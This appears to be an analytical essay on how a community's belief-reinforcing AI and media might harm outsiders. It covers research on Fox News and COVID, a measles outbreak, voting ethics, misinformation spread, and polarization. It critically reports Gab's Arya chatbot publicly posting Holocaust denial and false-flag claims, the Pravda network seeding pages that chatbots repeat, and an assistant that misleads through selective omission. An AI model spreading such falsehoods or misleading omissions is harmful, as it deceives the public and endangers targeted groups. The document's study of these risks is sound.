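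These results are also hard to use as evidence about outsiders, because county records count everyone who died, whether they watched Hannity or not, and nobody has counted the non-viewers separately. To estimate who the extra victims were, the researchers built a model of the epidemic in which at most about 2 percent of people had shifted towards Hannity. In the model, about 5 percent of the extra deaths were in this group. The other 95 percent were among everyone else, including other Fox viewers and even Hannity's existing regulars. The model also assumed that when two people met, the less careful one determined the risk of infection. That is a reasonable guess about a contagious disease, and the researchers urge caution about the estimate.

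It is also unclear whether Hannity's audience held a false belief for the whole period. For much of February, politicians of both parties and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, suggested that the virus would probably be contained. Carlson's viewers took precautions sooner than Hannity's, though Carlson later gave airtime to a virologist who called the virus a Chinese bioweapon. A show can therefore spread dubious claims and still leave its audience less dangerous to others.

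### Staying at home

Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, measured conduct more directly, using location data from about 8 million mobile phones. They compared areas where Fox News had a lower channel number with areas where it had a higher one. Viewers flicking through the channels tend to stop at low numbers, and cable companies had assigned the numbers years earlier almost at random, as the researchers explain in ProMarket's *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020). If people stay at home less where Fox has a low number, the extra viewing is a likely cause.

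A 10 percent increase in Fox viewing in a zip code lowered compliance with stay-at-home advice by 0.76 percentage points. Simonov and colleagues had estimated 1.3 points in their 2020 working paper. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive. *The safest time to fly*, a separate study that also used channel numbers, similarly found that people cut their travel more in counties where Fox was harder to come across, but only after the government declared a national emergency.

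These studies compare more Fox with less Fox, while Bursztyn and colleagues compare one Fox show with another, so they measure setbacks from different baselines. According to the working paper's announcement, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was what Fox broadcast that spring or what it had broadcast for years. Phone data also measure whether people left home, not whether they infected anyone. Bursztyn and colleagues found an effect of at most about 0.8 points on staying at home, which they could not distinguish from noise in another set of phone data, and they doubt that it explains the deaths. They suspect that hand-washing and avoiding crowds mattered more in those weeks.

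### Measles in Gaines County

The injury itself is easier to follow with measles. In late January 2025 an outbreak began in Gaines County, Texas, on the border with New Mexico. *Texas announces end of West Texas measles outbreak* (Texas Department of State Health Services, 2025) lists 762 confirmed cases by August 18. More than two thirds were in children, 99 people were hospitalized, and two school-aged children died. Fox News reported that 414 of the cases were in Gaines County. Experts told Governing (2025) that the true number of infections was probably much higher.

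The virus first spread in close-knit Mennonite communities with low vaccination rates, according to PBS's *Texas says measles outbreak that sickened 762 people is over*. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that it then spread to more than ten Texas counties, to New Mexico, Oklahoma and Kansas, and to Mexico. In the state of Chihuahua, a child who had visited Gaines County started an outbreak that had reached 3,854 cases and 13 deaths by August. An unvaccinated adult in New Mexico also died in March, though the state's health department described its cases only as part of a larger regional outbreak.

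We don't know how many of these people were outsiders, because the Texas totals don't separate Mennonites from their neighbours, and Chihuahua has large Mennonite communities of its own. It would also be a mistake to blame the outbreak on AI. Gaines County's vaccination rate for kindergartners, which Style Magazine's *Measles outbreak is over, Texas health officials say* ranks among the lowest in the state, was low long before any community had a chatbot. Texas has let parents refuse school vaccines on grounds of conscience since 2003. False belief may not be the whole explanation, since some families have little contact with doctors. The outbreak does show how decisions inside a group can expose people outside it to a disease.

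A short calculation shows how strongly that exposure depends on the vaccination rate. The *basic reproduction number* is the average number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. For measles, epidemiologists often use 12 to 18. Take 12, and suppose the vaccine protects 97 percent of those who receive it. The number of people each case infects is then

12 × (1 − share vaccinated × 0.97).

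At 95 percent coverage this gives 12 × 0.0785, or about 0.94. Each case infects slightly less than one other person on average, so outbreaks fade out. At 80 percent coverage it gives 12 × 0.224, or about 2.7, so one case leads to about 19 new ones in the third round of infection. The margin at 95 percent is thin, because with a basic reproduction number of 18 instead of 12, each case would infect about 1.4 others.

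Outsiders can do little to protect themselves from this. In a town of 1,000 people with 95 percent coverage, the vaccine will have failed in about 28 of those who received it. At 80 percent coverage the figure is slightly lower, at 24, because fewer people had the vaccine, but an uninterrupted outbreak would reach about nine in ten of them. People whose weakened immune systems rule out a live vaccine face the same danger, as do babies, since American children normally get their first dose at about twelve months.

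The calculation assumes that anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, but members of a close-knit church mostly meet each other. If only half of them have had the vaccine, each case among them could infect about six others even though the county as a whole looked safe. Because members mix less with outsiders, fewer infections reach outsiders, which gives them some protection. A county average can therefore understate the danger to members while overstating the danger to their neighbours.

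A baby who catches measles from a member's child is one of the strongest cases of harm to an outsider. She has suffered a definite loss and took no part in the decision not to vaccinate. Unlike readers of vaccine-sceptical posts on Facebook, she had no claim to weigh or reject. It is more debatable what others owe her. They don't have to keep the town free of germs, but a parent who brings a feverish, unvaccinated child to a crowded clinic during an outbreak without warning anyone creates a definite risk of damage, which Mill considered enough to justify interference.

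### Voting on a false belief

Voting also affects outsiders. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that a vote gives the voter power over other people. He concluded that the vote is a trust, which she must use for the public good, so he opposed the secret ballot in most political elections. On this view, the liberty that protects what a member prays for does not extend to how she votes.

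Suppose a town votes on a tax to repair its flood barrier. One group's assistant tells members that officials have faked the river measurements, and 400 of them vote against the tax, which fails by 150 votes. The tax would have passed if 76 of them had voted for it. The next spring the river floods their neighbours' houses.

The neighbours could use an argument from Jason Brennan's *Polluting the Polls* (2009), which holds that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote owe it to others to be well informed and reasonably unbiased. On this view, someone who can't manage this should not vote, just as a person with an unsteady hand should not perform surgery.

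Brennan admits that a single bad vote does almost no harm. In his example, the better candidate would add $33 billion to the economy, about 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5 percent chance of choosing that candidate. The expected cost of one bad vote is then a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. Driving to the polling station endangers other people far more. The figure is this small partly because the formula treats the 50.5 percent as exact. If it might be 49.9 or 50.1, a deciding vote becomes much more likely. Brennan therefore bases the duty on the harm bad voters do together. He argues that people should not take part in a collectively harmful activity when they can easily stay out of it, and he compares bad voting with air pollution from cars. The argument fits the flood vote better than a national election, since the 400 members relied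 on the same false claim and had enough votes to decide the result.

Brennan's standard concerns how people form their beliefs more than whether the beliefs are true. *The Ethics of Voting*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that he asks voters only to be justified in thinking that their choice serves the common good. If a member knows that her assistant will affirm the group's view regardless of the evidence, she votes badly when she relies on it, even if it happens to be right. But if the group told her that the assistant was impartial, and it showed her convincing fake data, she may be justified and still help to flood her neighbours. Most of the blame would then lie with the people who set up the assistant.

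Some evidence suggests that the sources people choose can change how they vote. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers to estimate that 2.5 extra minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers affected. This is a measure of persuasion, which can work through true stories as well as false ones. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 13,744 people after the 2020 election. Fox viewers who regularly watched its opinion shows were 17 points more likely than other Fox viewers to believe the false claim that Trump had won more votes than Biden. The researchers note that this is only a correlation.

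The main reply to Brennan appeals to political equality. The philosopher David Estlund asks anyone who claims the right to rule because they know more, "who made you boss?" Brennan accepted the point in 2009. He argued that every adult should keep an equal vote, and that parties would abuse any test of voters' knowledge to shut out their opponents. He thought that bad voters do wrong but that nobody may stop them. He later argued, according to Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2016), that citizens have a right to competent government and that only the politically competent should vote.

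In *Depoliticising the Polls*, González-Ricoy objects even to the earlier version. He argues that citizens of a democracy disagree about what is good, so nobody can define a bad vote without taking sides in the disagreements that voting is supposed to settle. This is persuasive where people differ over values, since a resident who would rather risk a wet basement than pay more tax has made no mistake. It is less persuasive about the river measurements, which are either fake or genuine. But a resident who thinks the measurements are fake marks the same box on the ballot as one who accepts the risk, and many voters would give both reasons.

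The neighbours had an equal say in the vote they lost, which also weakens their claim that the members wronged them. If people had a right never to lose to mistaken voters, each side would use it to disqualify the other. So losing a vote usually sets people back without wronging them. This defence is weaker when the losers had no vote, as with children, or when the majority takes away something that no majority may take.

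### Tracing an injury to a community's AI

It is unclear whether any outsider has yet been injured because a member followed a community-tuned AI. A convincing case would need the conversation in which the AI made the false claim, evidence that the member acted on it, and some reason to think she would otherwise have acted differently. Most such conversations are private. Health officials could trace measles from Gaines County to Chihuahua through one child's journey, but a parent's fear of vaccines may develop over several years from a sermon, a cousin and a chatbot.

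Statistics could fill part of the gap, though not for small groups. *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* each had at least 4 million viewers a day in early 2020, enough for their effects to show up in county records. If a congregation of 500 caused a death in the next street, comparing counties would not detect it. Effects would be easier to detect if a company that supplies many churches gave its assistant to some congregations a year before others, for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers could then compare vaccination rates in the two groups, followed by infections among their neighbours.

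## False claims that reach people outside the group

A group's false beliefs can harm outsiders who never hear them, as when a baby catches measles from an unvaccinated person in a waiting room. Other outsiders hear the false claim itself, from a cousin or in a thread on X, and it may change what they think before anyone acts on it. No published study seems to have traced a false claim from a community's own AI to an outsider who came to believe it, but researchers have measured parts of that process, mostly for claims that people wrote, broadcast or reposted.

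### What the hearer loses

False claims do the most obvious harm when the people who hear them believe them. Harris, in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology*, describes Edgar Maddison Welch, who took a gun into a Washington pizzeria in December 2016 because material on YouTube and elsewhere had convinced him that senior Democrats trafficked children there. Harris thinks dramatic cases like this distract from less noticeable effects. Misinformation can also lower people's trust in good sources and distort how they interpret evidence.

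His example of lost trust is Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer. The army sent Onoda to a Philippine island in 1944, and he was still fighting there about thirty years later. His training had taught him to expect faked messages, so he dismissed newspapers from peacetime Japan, signed photographs of his family, and even his brother, who stood on a hill with a microphone and sang a song from his school days. When the brother's voice cracked with emotion, Onoda concluded that an impersonator had made a mistake.

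Few people have Onoda's training, but someone who has noticed several invented vaccine stories may start to doubt the genuine safety data too, and so lose a true belief without adopting a false one. Harris adds that exaggerated reports of how much misinformation there is can have the same effect.

A person can also keep believing a truth but no longer know it. *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* (Blake-Turner, 2020) starts from a theory on which a person knows a claim if and only if her evidence rules out every relevant alternative to it. An alternative is anything that can't be true at the same time as the claim. Suppose a butler has committed a murder and the only other suspects are the valet and the gardener. A detective whose witness rules out both of them knows that the butler did it. Then somebody mentions that the butler has an identical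 twin, whom the witness couldn't have told apart from the butler. The detective is still right, and her evidence hasn't changed, but she no longer knows that the butler did it.

Blake-Turner applies this to an example from American football. In 2016 the quarterback Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence, and most of his supporters and critics agreed that he was the first quarterback to make a political protest this way. In 2018 a screenshot circulated claiming that another quarterback, Tim Tebow, had knelt in 2012 to protest against abortion. A reader who doesn't believe the screenshot may still be unable to rule out its claim, just as she can't rule out that the number of stars is even. Even if she does rule it out, she may begin to wonder whether some other player knelt before Kaepernick, which is harder to rule out.

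One objection is that this makes knowledge too fragile. Blake-Turner replies that people keep their knowledge when they have plenty of evidence against a false claim. If a stranger at a bus station says that Barack Obama was born in Argentina, most people still know where he was born, because reputable investigators have debunked the claim. Someone who had almost no evidence to begin with does lose that knowledge, and Blake-Turner thinks this is the right result. If he is right, the danger is greatest on obscure topics, such as whether spirulina supplies vitamin B12, where most people have much less evidence.

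Losing knowledge in this way is probably not a harm by itself. Suppose a neighbour tells a mother that honey is safe for babies. She doesn't believe it, but she can't rule it out, and she doesn't give her baby any. Her baby is fine, and so far she has lost only some confidence. A second neighbour might persuade her, so there is a risk of later harm. But she has no claim against being told about possibilities she can't exclude. Honest doctors often mention such possibilities, and some of the possibilities turn out to be false. For a false claim to meet both the interest premise and the wrong premise, the hearer usually has to believe it or give up a truth, in a way that affects her health, money or choices. Someone must also have been careless or dishonest.

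### Conversation

What a community's AI tells its members will probably reach outsiders mostly through conversation, which leaves few records. The best evidence on this kind of spread is a laboratory experiment about television, *No Need to Watch* (Druckman, Levendusky and McLain 2018). Some participants watched partisan news and then discussed it with people who hadn't seen it. The discussion shifted the non-viewers' opinions, so studies that measure only viewers may underestimate the effects of partisan media. How the effect spread depended on whether the group contained only fellow partisans or also people from the other side.

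That experiment measured opinions rather than false beliefs about facts, and the researchers arranged the conversations, whereas at home a viewer may never bring the subject up. A discussion partner from the same party is also more like the vegan's sister who has given up meat and dairy but never joined the group than the geologist who lives next to a creationist congregation. If conversation carries false claims out of a community, people who already share part of its outlook are probably the most exposed.

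Conversation about practical subjects, such as what to feed a baby, can satisfy all four premises for harm. The hearer trusts the speaker and cannot discount the advice for coming from a chatbot unless the speaker mentions it. The setback premise is the uncertain one, because no study has measured what members of any community with its own AI would otherwise have told outsiders.

### Heavy reposting

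Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 Twitter accounts to registered American voters and followed this panel from August to November 2020. They counted a political link as fake news if it led to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial procedures that keep news accurate. About 7 percent of the political news links that the panel shared on an average day met this definition. A group of 2,107 people, or 0.3 percent of the panel, accounted for 80 percent of the tweets with such links.

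Among panel members, 5.2 percent followed at least one of these "supersharers." Fake news made up 4.11 percent of the political news available to their average follower, compared with 1.66 percent for the average panel member. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the content from fake news sites that the average follower could see, and for 11.3 percent of followers, they were the only followed accounts that shared any. The average supersharer was 58 years old, 59 percent were women, and 64 percent were registered Republicans.

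These findings measure the reach of the claims, not whether people believed them. The followers chose whom to follow, and many presumably agreed with what they saw. Among the tenth of the panel that consumed the most fake news, 22 percent followed a supersharer, so part of the audience already had a large appetite for such material. The definition of fake news also covers whole sites, so an accurate article on a listed site counts as fake.

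A community's AI may not add much to the spread of false claims outside the group. The researchers found little sign of automation, and at most about 7 percent of supersharers could have been bots. Three quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets. Someone who already shares 16 political links a day by retweeting has plenty to share, so an assistant that drafts posts for her may change her output very little. The assistant would matter more if it invented new claims or wrote about local matters that national sites ignore.

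If the same 0.3 percent applied to a congregation of 500, one or two members would do most of the reposting. Those members would bear much of the responsibility, while a congregation that had never asked anyone to post might bear very little. Most such members are probably sincere. Blake-Turner argues that people should reproach even those who pass on fake news through no fault of their own, because criticism helps establish good habits where many people ignore them or don't know them. That would be a reason to correct sincere members, but not proof that they had wronged their followers.

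### Members who post elsewhere

Members of a closed group often also post in ordinary forums, where they meet people who weren't looking for the group. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and West studied this in *Stranger Danger!* (2023), using three forums that Reddit later banned: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump; r/GenderCritical, for feminists who hold that gender derives from biological sex; and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntary celibates.

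The researchers identified people who had never posted in one of these forums and who received a first reply from one of its members elsewhere on Reddit. They matched each person with someone who seemed equally likely to get such a reply but didn't, based on the text of the comment, the popularity of the thread, and how close the person's usual forums were to the fringe one. Over the next eight weeks, those who got the reply were up to 4.2 percentage points more likely to post in the fringe forum. When the exchange took place in a right-leaning forum, the difference was 15.6 points. Toxic replies drew in more people than polite ones. The researchers repeated the test with forums about climate change, basketball and a video game, and found very small effects or none.

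Russo and colleagues counted anyone who posted once as having joined, so some of the newcomers may have come to argue. Joining a forum also doesn't mean believing what people say there. Matching can't remove every hidden difference either. They acknowledge that a young man with relationship troubles might be more likely to find r/Incels whether or not anyone from it replies to him.

Even if the recruitment effect is entirely real, most of it isn't harm to outsiders. Someone who joins r/GenderCritical after an interesting exchange has made a choice that Mill would leave to her, and she is now a member. She would have a much stronger complaint if the person who replied to her had lied about what the group believes. Recruitment matters to other outsiders mainly because each new member can spread the group's claims to her relatives and neighbours.

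After Reddit banned the three forums, many of their members moved to new sites with looser rules but kept posting on Reddit. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,478 of these people with similar former members who stayed only on Reddit, for eighteen weeks before and after each ban. An automated tool scored how rude or disrespectful their Reddit posts were. Both groups became more toxic after the bans, but toxicity rose by an extra 20 to 41 percent, depending on the forum, among those who had joined the new sites. The gap began to widen faster after about eight weeks, when most of those who moved started posting on the new sites. This timing makes it more likely that the new sites contributed, though those who moved may have been angrier about the ban to begin with.

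The study shows that what people do in a closed space can change how they treat others outside it. But a rude reply is not a false claim, and most rude replies are what Feinberg would call offences rather than harms. Researchers could test whether the same happens with false claims by fact-checking what members post elsewhere before and after their community launches an assistant.

### A bot that answers in public

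Gab's chatbot, Arya, can reach outsiders directly, without a member passing on its claims. On July 12, 2025, Gab invited users of X to tag Arya's account in any thread and get a public answer. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted over 92,000 posts that tagged the account within a few weeks, and the account answered more than 56,000 of them. In one reply the Alliance collected, Arya questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. In another, it presented Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023 as a false flag, meaning an attack staged to blame someone else. The account also started conversations, for example by asking users for their favourite conspiracy theory.

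People who tag Arya have chosen to use it, even if some don't know who runs it. The outsiders are people who scroll down the thread and find its answer there. The same count gives more than 9 million impressions, or about 160 per reply. An impression means only that a post appeared on a screen, and the figure may include posts by the users who tagged the account. The page also lists 45 trillion impressions for posts that tag Grok, or about a million each, which is hard to believe, so its figure for Arya needs some caution. About one in four of the account's posts were on topics the group tracks (antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel), but a post about Israel need not be false or hateful.

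The false claims are easier to attribute here than on any other route, because Gab set up the model, opened the account and invited the questions. It can't say that a member garbled the message. The case that Gab acted wrongly is also fairly strong, since anyone who answers factual questions from the public has some duty to check the answers, and historians settled the basic facts of the Holocaust long ago. Jewish users also have an interest at stake whether or not they read the thread, because others may come to despise or threaten them as a result.

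The premise that Arya's replies set readers back is much weaker, since nobody has measured whether readers believed them. It is also unclear what readers would have seen without Arya. A user might have tagged Grok and got an accurate answer, since people had tagged Grok in over 44 million posts since March 2025. But a thread about who secretly runs the banks may have attracted similar replies from human users anyway. An experiment could settle part of this by showing people the same thread with Arya's answer, an accurate answer, or no answer, and then asking what they believe.

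### Pages that other models read

An outsider can block Arya's account, but a community's claims are harder to avoid if they appear in a general chatbot's answers. The chatbot may have been trained on web pages that contain the claims, or it may find them when it searches for sources. AI makes it easier to spread claims this way because a group can publish thousands of pages without writing them.

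The largest example comes from a company rather than a community. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model, which soon had more than a million articles. xAI presented it as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. They asked four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) to rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour.

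The models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles as biased in one direction or the other, compared with 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia was more positive about politicians from parties on the economic right and more negative about socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia tended to favour. The percentages depend heavily on which model did the rating, since Claude rated only 25 percent of all articles as neutral and DeepSeek 87 percent. But all four models rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, even Grok, which found the smallest difference. The researchers took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage, but when they left the definition out for a sample of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same.

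This is evidence of slant rather than falsehood, because an article can flatter a finance minister without saying anything false. Vlahos and colleagues cite other studies that found poorer sourcing in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, especially on controversial topics, though those studies examined an earlier version. Grokipedia also has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, so its wider influence would have to come through other models. Some reportedly cite it, but it is unknown how often ordinary users get worse answers as a result.

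The Pravda network has attracted more alarm. It is a group of pro-Russian websites whose pages, published in many languages, are mostly copied from Russian state media and Telegram channels rather than written by AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only about 5 percent of answers repeated such claims and about 8 percent referred to the network's sites. The references mostly came up on topics where reliable sources had published little. Some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true, which may explain part of the difference. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests.

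A natural-health group that published its assistant's answers as web pages could have a similar effect on a small scale. Its pages would have the most influence on questions nobody else has answered, such as whether a rare herb is safe with a particular heart drug. An outsider who asked a general chatbot that question and received the group's answer would have a strong complaint, because she had chosen a source she thought was independent of the group. The company behind the chatbot would share the responsibility, since it decides which pages its model may rely on.

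If a general chatbot has absorbed false claims from the community's pages, it is a less reliable baseline for judging the community's AI. The chatbot gives wrong answers too, so the community's AI looks less harmful by comparison, although outsiders are worse off. A fair comparison would use the answers the chatbot would have given if the community had never published its pages.

### Reach multiplied by persuasion

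A claim can travel far and persuade hardly anyone, or persuade nearly everyone who hears it but travel no further than one kitchen. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined the two. For each story about the COVID-19 vaccine, they estimated

effect = number of people who saw it × average change per person

and then added up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hoax puts off 20 of every 10,000 people who see it, while a misleading headline puts off only 2. If the hoax reaches 10,000 people and the headline reaches a million, the hoax puts off 20 people and the headline 200.

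To measure persuasion, the researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on features such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), one feature reliably predicted the effect: how strongly a headline suggested the vaccine was bad for a person's health. The researchers used these results to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 links popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then multiplied each prediction by the number of users who had seen the link.

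Stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated the most per view, but they received only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million. The most popular story, from a respected news outlet, received 54.9 million views. Its headline reported that a doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination, which strongly hinted at a connection, but the article said the cause of death was uncertain. The researchers estimated that, in total, unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions 46 times as much as flagged ones did.

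VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports an estimate that without the unflagged stories, vaccination intentions among Facebook's 233 million American users would have been 2.3 percentage points higher, which was translated into about 3 million more vaccinated people. Since 2.3 percent of 233 million is about 5.4 million, the lower figure presumably allows for people who intend to get vaccinated and never do. The data cover only links, so photos, videos and plain text posts would add to the total. But the estimate could also be too high, because people may pay more attention to a headline in a survey than while scrolling through Facebook, and the tenth alarming headline may have less effect than the first. The 46-fold gap is more trustworthy than the 3 million, because an error that inflates every story's effect equally doesn't change the ratio.

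By this calculation, the likely contribution of a single community looks tiny. If each of 500 members passes a false claim to four outsiders, the claim is heard 2,000 times. Even if hearing something from a friend were fifty times as persuasive as seeing a headline, those conversations would have the effect of 100,000 headline views, less than 0.2 percent of the audience for the story about the doctor. For public health across a country, newspaper editors may matter far more than any congregation's chatbot. But an outsider who follows the advice and falls ill is harmed just as much, however few others are affected.

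The finding about unflagged stories also implies that an assistant could mislead outsiders without stating anything false. A natural-health assistant could answer every question about vaccines with genuine reports of people who died soon after being vaccinated, and never mention how many people die in any two-week period without having just been vaccinated. Because each report would be accurate, fact-checkers would have nothing to flag, and a member could truthfully repeat one to an outsider, who would still end up with a false idea of the risk. The community would be responsible for the omission if it had told the assistant to leave out the comparison. Tests that count only an assistant's false statements would miss such omissions.

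### How serious a threat misinformation is

Researchers disagree about whether misinformation does much damage. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioural research and found that the average person sees little false or inflammatory content online. Most of it goes to a small fringe with strong motives to look for it. The supersharer study is fairly consistent with this, at least for sharing.

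The philosopher Dan Williams treats misinformation largely as a symptom of deeper problems, such as distrust of institutions. In *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023), he describes a market in which people reward whoever supplies good-sounding reasons for what they already want to believe. A belief-reinforcing AI can supply such reasons very easily. If Williams is right, though, its users would have found reasons elsewhere, and outsiders who don't want the conclusion have little use for the reasons. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that fear of misinformation is a poor justification for government control of speech.

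Ecker and colleagues (2024) argued in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* that the sceptics underrate the danger. They reject the complaint that nobody can say objectively what misinformation is, since the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt that the Holocaust happened and that widespread fraud did not decide the 2020 American election. Harris calls the sceptical view a useful corrective but too optimistic. Many of the reassuring studies count only sites that are consistently unreliable, and most of them come from Western countries. A small number of deceived people can also decide a close election. Some of the harm is private. The Reddit forum r/QAnonCasualties collects stories from people whose relatives became absorbed in QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of the one that Welch believed.

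Part of this dispute is over what counts as misinformation. The Facebook study supports the sceptics if the term means only stories that fact-checkers have flagged, because hardly anyone saw those, but it supports the people who are worried if misleading headlines also count. Duncan Watts co-wrote both that study and the sceptical review. They are consistent because the review is about false and inflammatory content, while most of the damage on Facebook came from stories that fact-checkers had not marked as false.

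The sceptics are probably right that no single community's AI will noticeably change what a whole country believes. But their evidence is mostly about averages, which can hide effects on members' relatives, colleagues and neighbours, the outsiders most likely to hear a community's claims. Budak and colleagues themselves say the risk of real harm is greatest where exposure is concentrated. If the members of one church talked two hundred neighbours out of the measles vaccine, the effect would not show up in a national survey, though it might be visible in the local kindergarten's vaccination rate.

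## Polarization as a harm to outsiders

Polarization, unlike misinformation, can occur without false claims. A community's members may become more extreme in their views or more hostile towards people who disagree with them. Researchers measure these changes differently, and outsiders usually have stronger grounds to complain about hostility than about extreme views.

### Opinions, feelings and guesses

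*Issue polarization* is the distance between groups' positions on policy or fact. Researchers usually ask people to place themselves on a scale, often from 0 for the far left to 10 for the far right, and compare the groups' averages. In *Mass polarization reduces political trust*, Kelly (2025) measures it in countries with many parties by adding up the distances between the average supporters of each pair of parties, weighted by the parties' vote shares.

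*Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust between political groups. Its standard measure is the *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Researchers subtract a person's rating of the other side from that person's rating of their own side. In an example from the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, someone who rates their own party 90 and the opposing party 10 scores 80. *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (Iyengar and Westwood, 2015) reports that the average gap in 2012 was about 49 points among American Democrats and 43 among Republicans. The *Election 2024 Report* records that after the election, Democrats rated other Democrats 75.9 on average, while Republicans rated Democrats 30.3.

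*Perceived polarization* is how far apart people think the sides are. Researchers can ask people to guess where each party's typical supporter stands, then compare the guesses with supporters' own stated views. The Democratic Strategist's *Dems Take Note* quotes Rachel Kleinfeld of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who writes that American voters are less divided on policy than they believe, and that the most politically engaged are the most mistaken.

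The three measures can give very different results for the same people. Suppose the two halves of a town average 4 and 6 on a ten-point question about policing, 2 points apart. If residents guess that the averages are 2 and 8, the perceived distance is 6 points. They might also rate their own side at 80 degrees and the other side at 30, a gap of 50 degrees.

People may exaggerate their dislike in a survey, so Iyengar and Westwood also used a test that is harder to fake. Participants sorted party symbols together with words such as "wonderful" and "awful" as fast as they could. People sort faster when the pairings match their existing associations. Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.95 standard deviations on this test, while white and black Americans differed by 0.61 on a racial version. The gap between the parties on the survey thermometer was larger, at 1.72. The hostility therefore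 seems real, though surveys may overstate it somewhat.

### From a member's opinions to an outsider's loss

The argument that polarization harms outsiders starts from the claim that a community's AI makes its members more extreme or more hostile. Hostile members then treat their opponents worse, refuse to compromise with them, or stop cooperating with institutions that everyone needs. Much of the resulting harm falls on outsiders, including some who never took a side.

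Research on like-minded groups gives the starting claim some support. Aylsworth and Castro, in *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Group Agents*, cite a mock-jury experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues (2000). Jurors who already favoured large punitive damages discussed the case together, and many then agreed to sums substantially higher than they had chosen alone. An assistant that always agrees with a member might also make that member's views more extreme, but only experiments on media and chatbots can show whether it does.

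The jurors became more extreme but not more hostile to people who disagreed, though the first change can lead to the second. *Beyond Observational Relationships*, which reports an experiment in ten countries, concludes that disputes over policy cause affective polarization. A community that sets out only to strengthen its members' convictions could therefore also make them dislike their neighbours.

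### How people treat the other side

Iyengar and Westwood tested whether Americans discriminate by party when the decision has nothing to do with politics. They told participants that a committee could not decide between two school leavers for a scholarship and wanted the public to choose. One student was president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans, and each had a grade average of 3.5 or 4.0. About 80 percent of Democrats and Republicans picked the student from their own party. Even when the other student had better grades, the probability of choosing that student never rose above 30 percent. When other participants chose between a white and a black student, 56 percent of the white participants picked the black student.

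Choosing a student cost the participants nothing, so Iyengar and Westwood also gave people $10 to divide with a stranger. In one experiment with 1,252 people, the researchers sometimes left out the stranger's party to provide a baseline for measuring harm. Compared with a stranger of unknown party, one from the participant's own party received 67 cents more and one from the opposing party received 63 cents less. Participants therefore penalised opponents as well as favouring their own party.

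In another version, the researchers tripled whatever the participant gave, and the stranger could send some of it back, so participants could gain by giving more to anyone who seemed trustworthy. Opponents still received 63 cents less, while the bonus for the participant's own party fell to 30 cents. *Tribalism in America* reports further evidence of division by party from similar games with a national sample in May 2019.

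Nobody owes a stranger a share of $10, so the opponents in these games had no claim to the missing 63 cents. But people who agree to pick the more deserving student for a scholarship owe both candidates fair consideration. A community member who hires staff, marks essays or lets flats has the same duty. Iyengar and Westwood acknowledge that in ordinary life people often don't know a stranger's party, which limits how often they can discriminate by it.

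These results also leave a gap in the harm argument. By changing the label on the stranger, the researchers showed that people treat opponents worse, but they did not change how hostile the participants felt. An AI that raises hostility will harm outsiders in this way only if people treat opponents worse as their hostility grows.

### What changes when hostility falls

To test this, researchers have changed people's feelings towards the other party and looked at what else changed. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five such experiments with 12,341 people in all, mostly using games in which participants exchanged money with someone from the other party. The experiments shifted feelings by as much as they had changed over three decades, but there was no evidence of an effect on many political outcomes, such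 as how participants reacted to information about their own representatives in Congress. Only answers to general questions about dealing with other people changed.

Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*. They corrected people's false impressions of the other party, reminded them of friends who supported it, or showed them rival politicians getting along. Each method reduced hostility, but none clearly reduced support for undemocratic candidates or for political violence.

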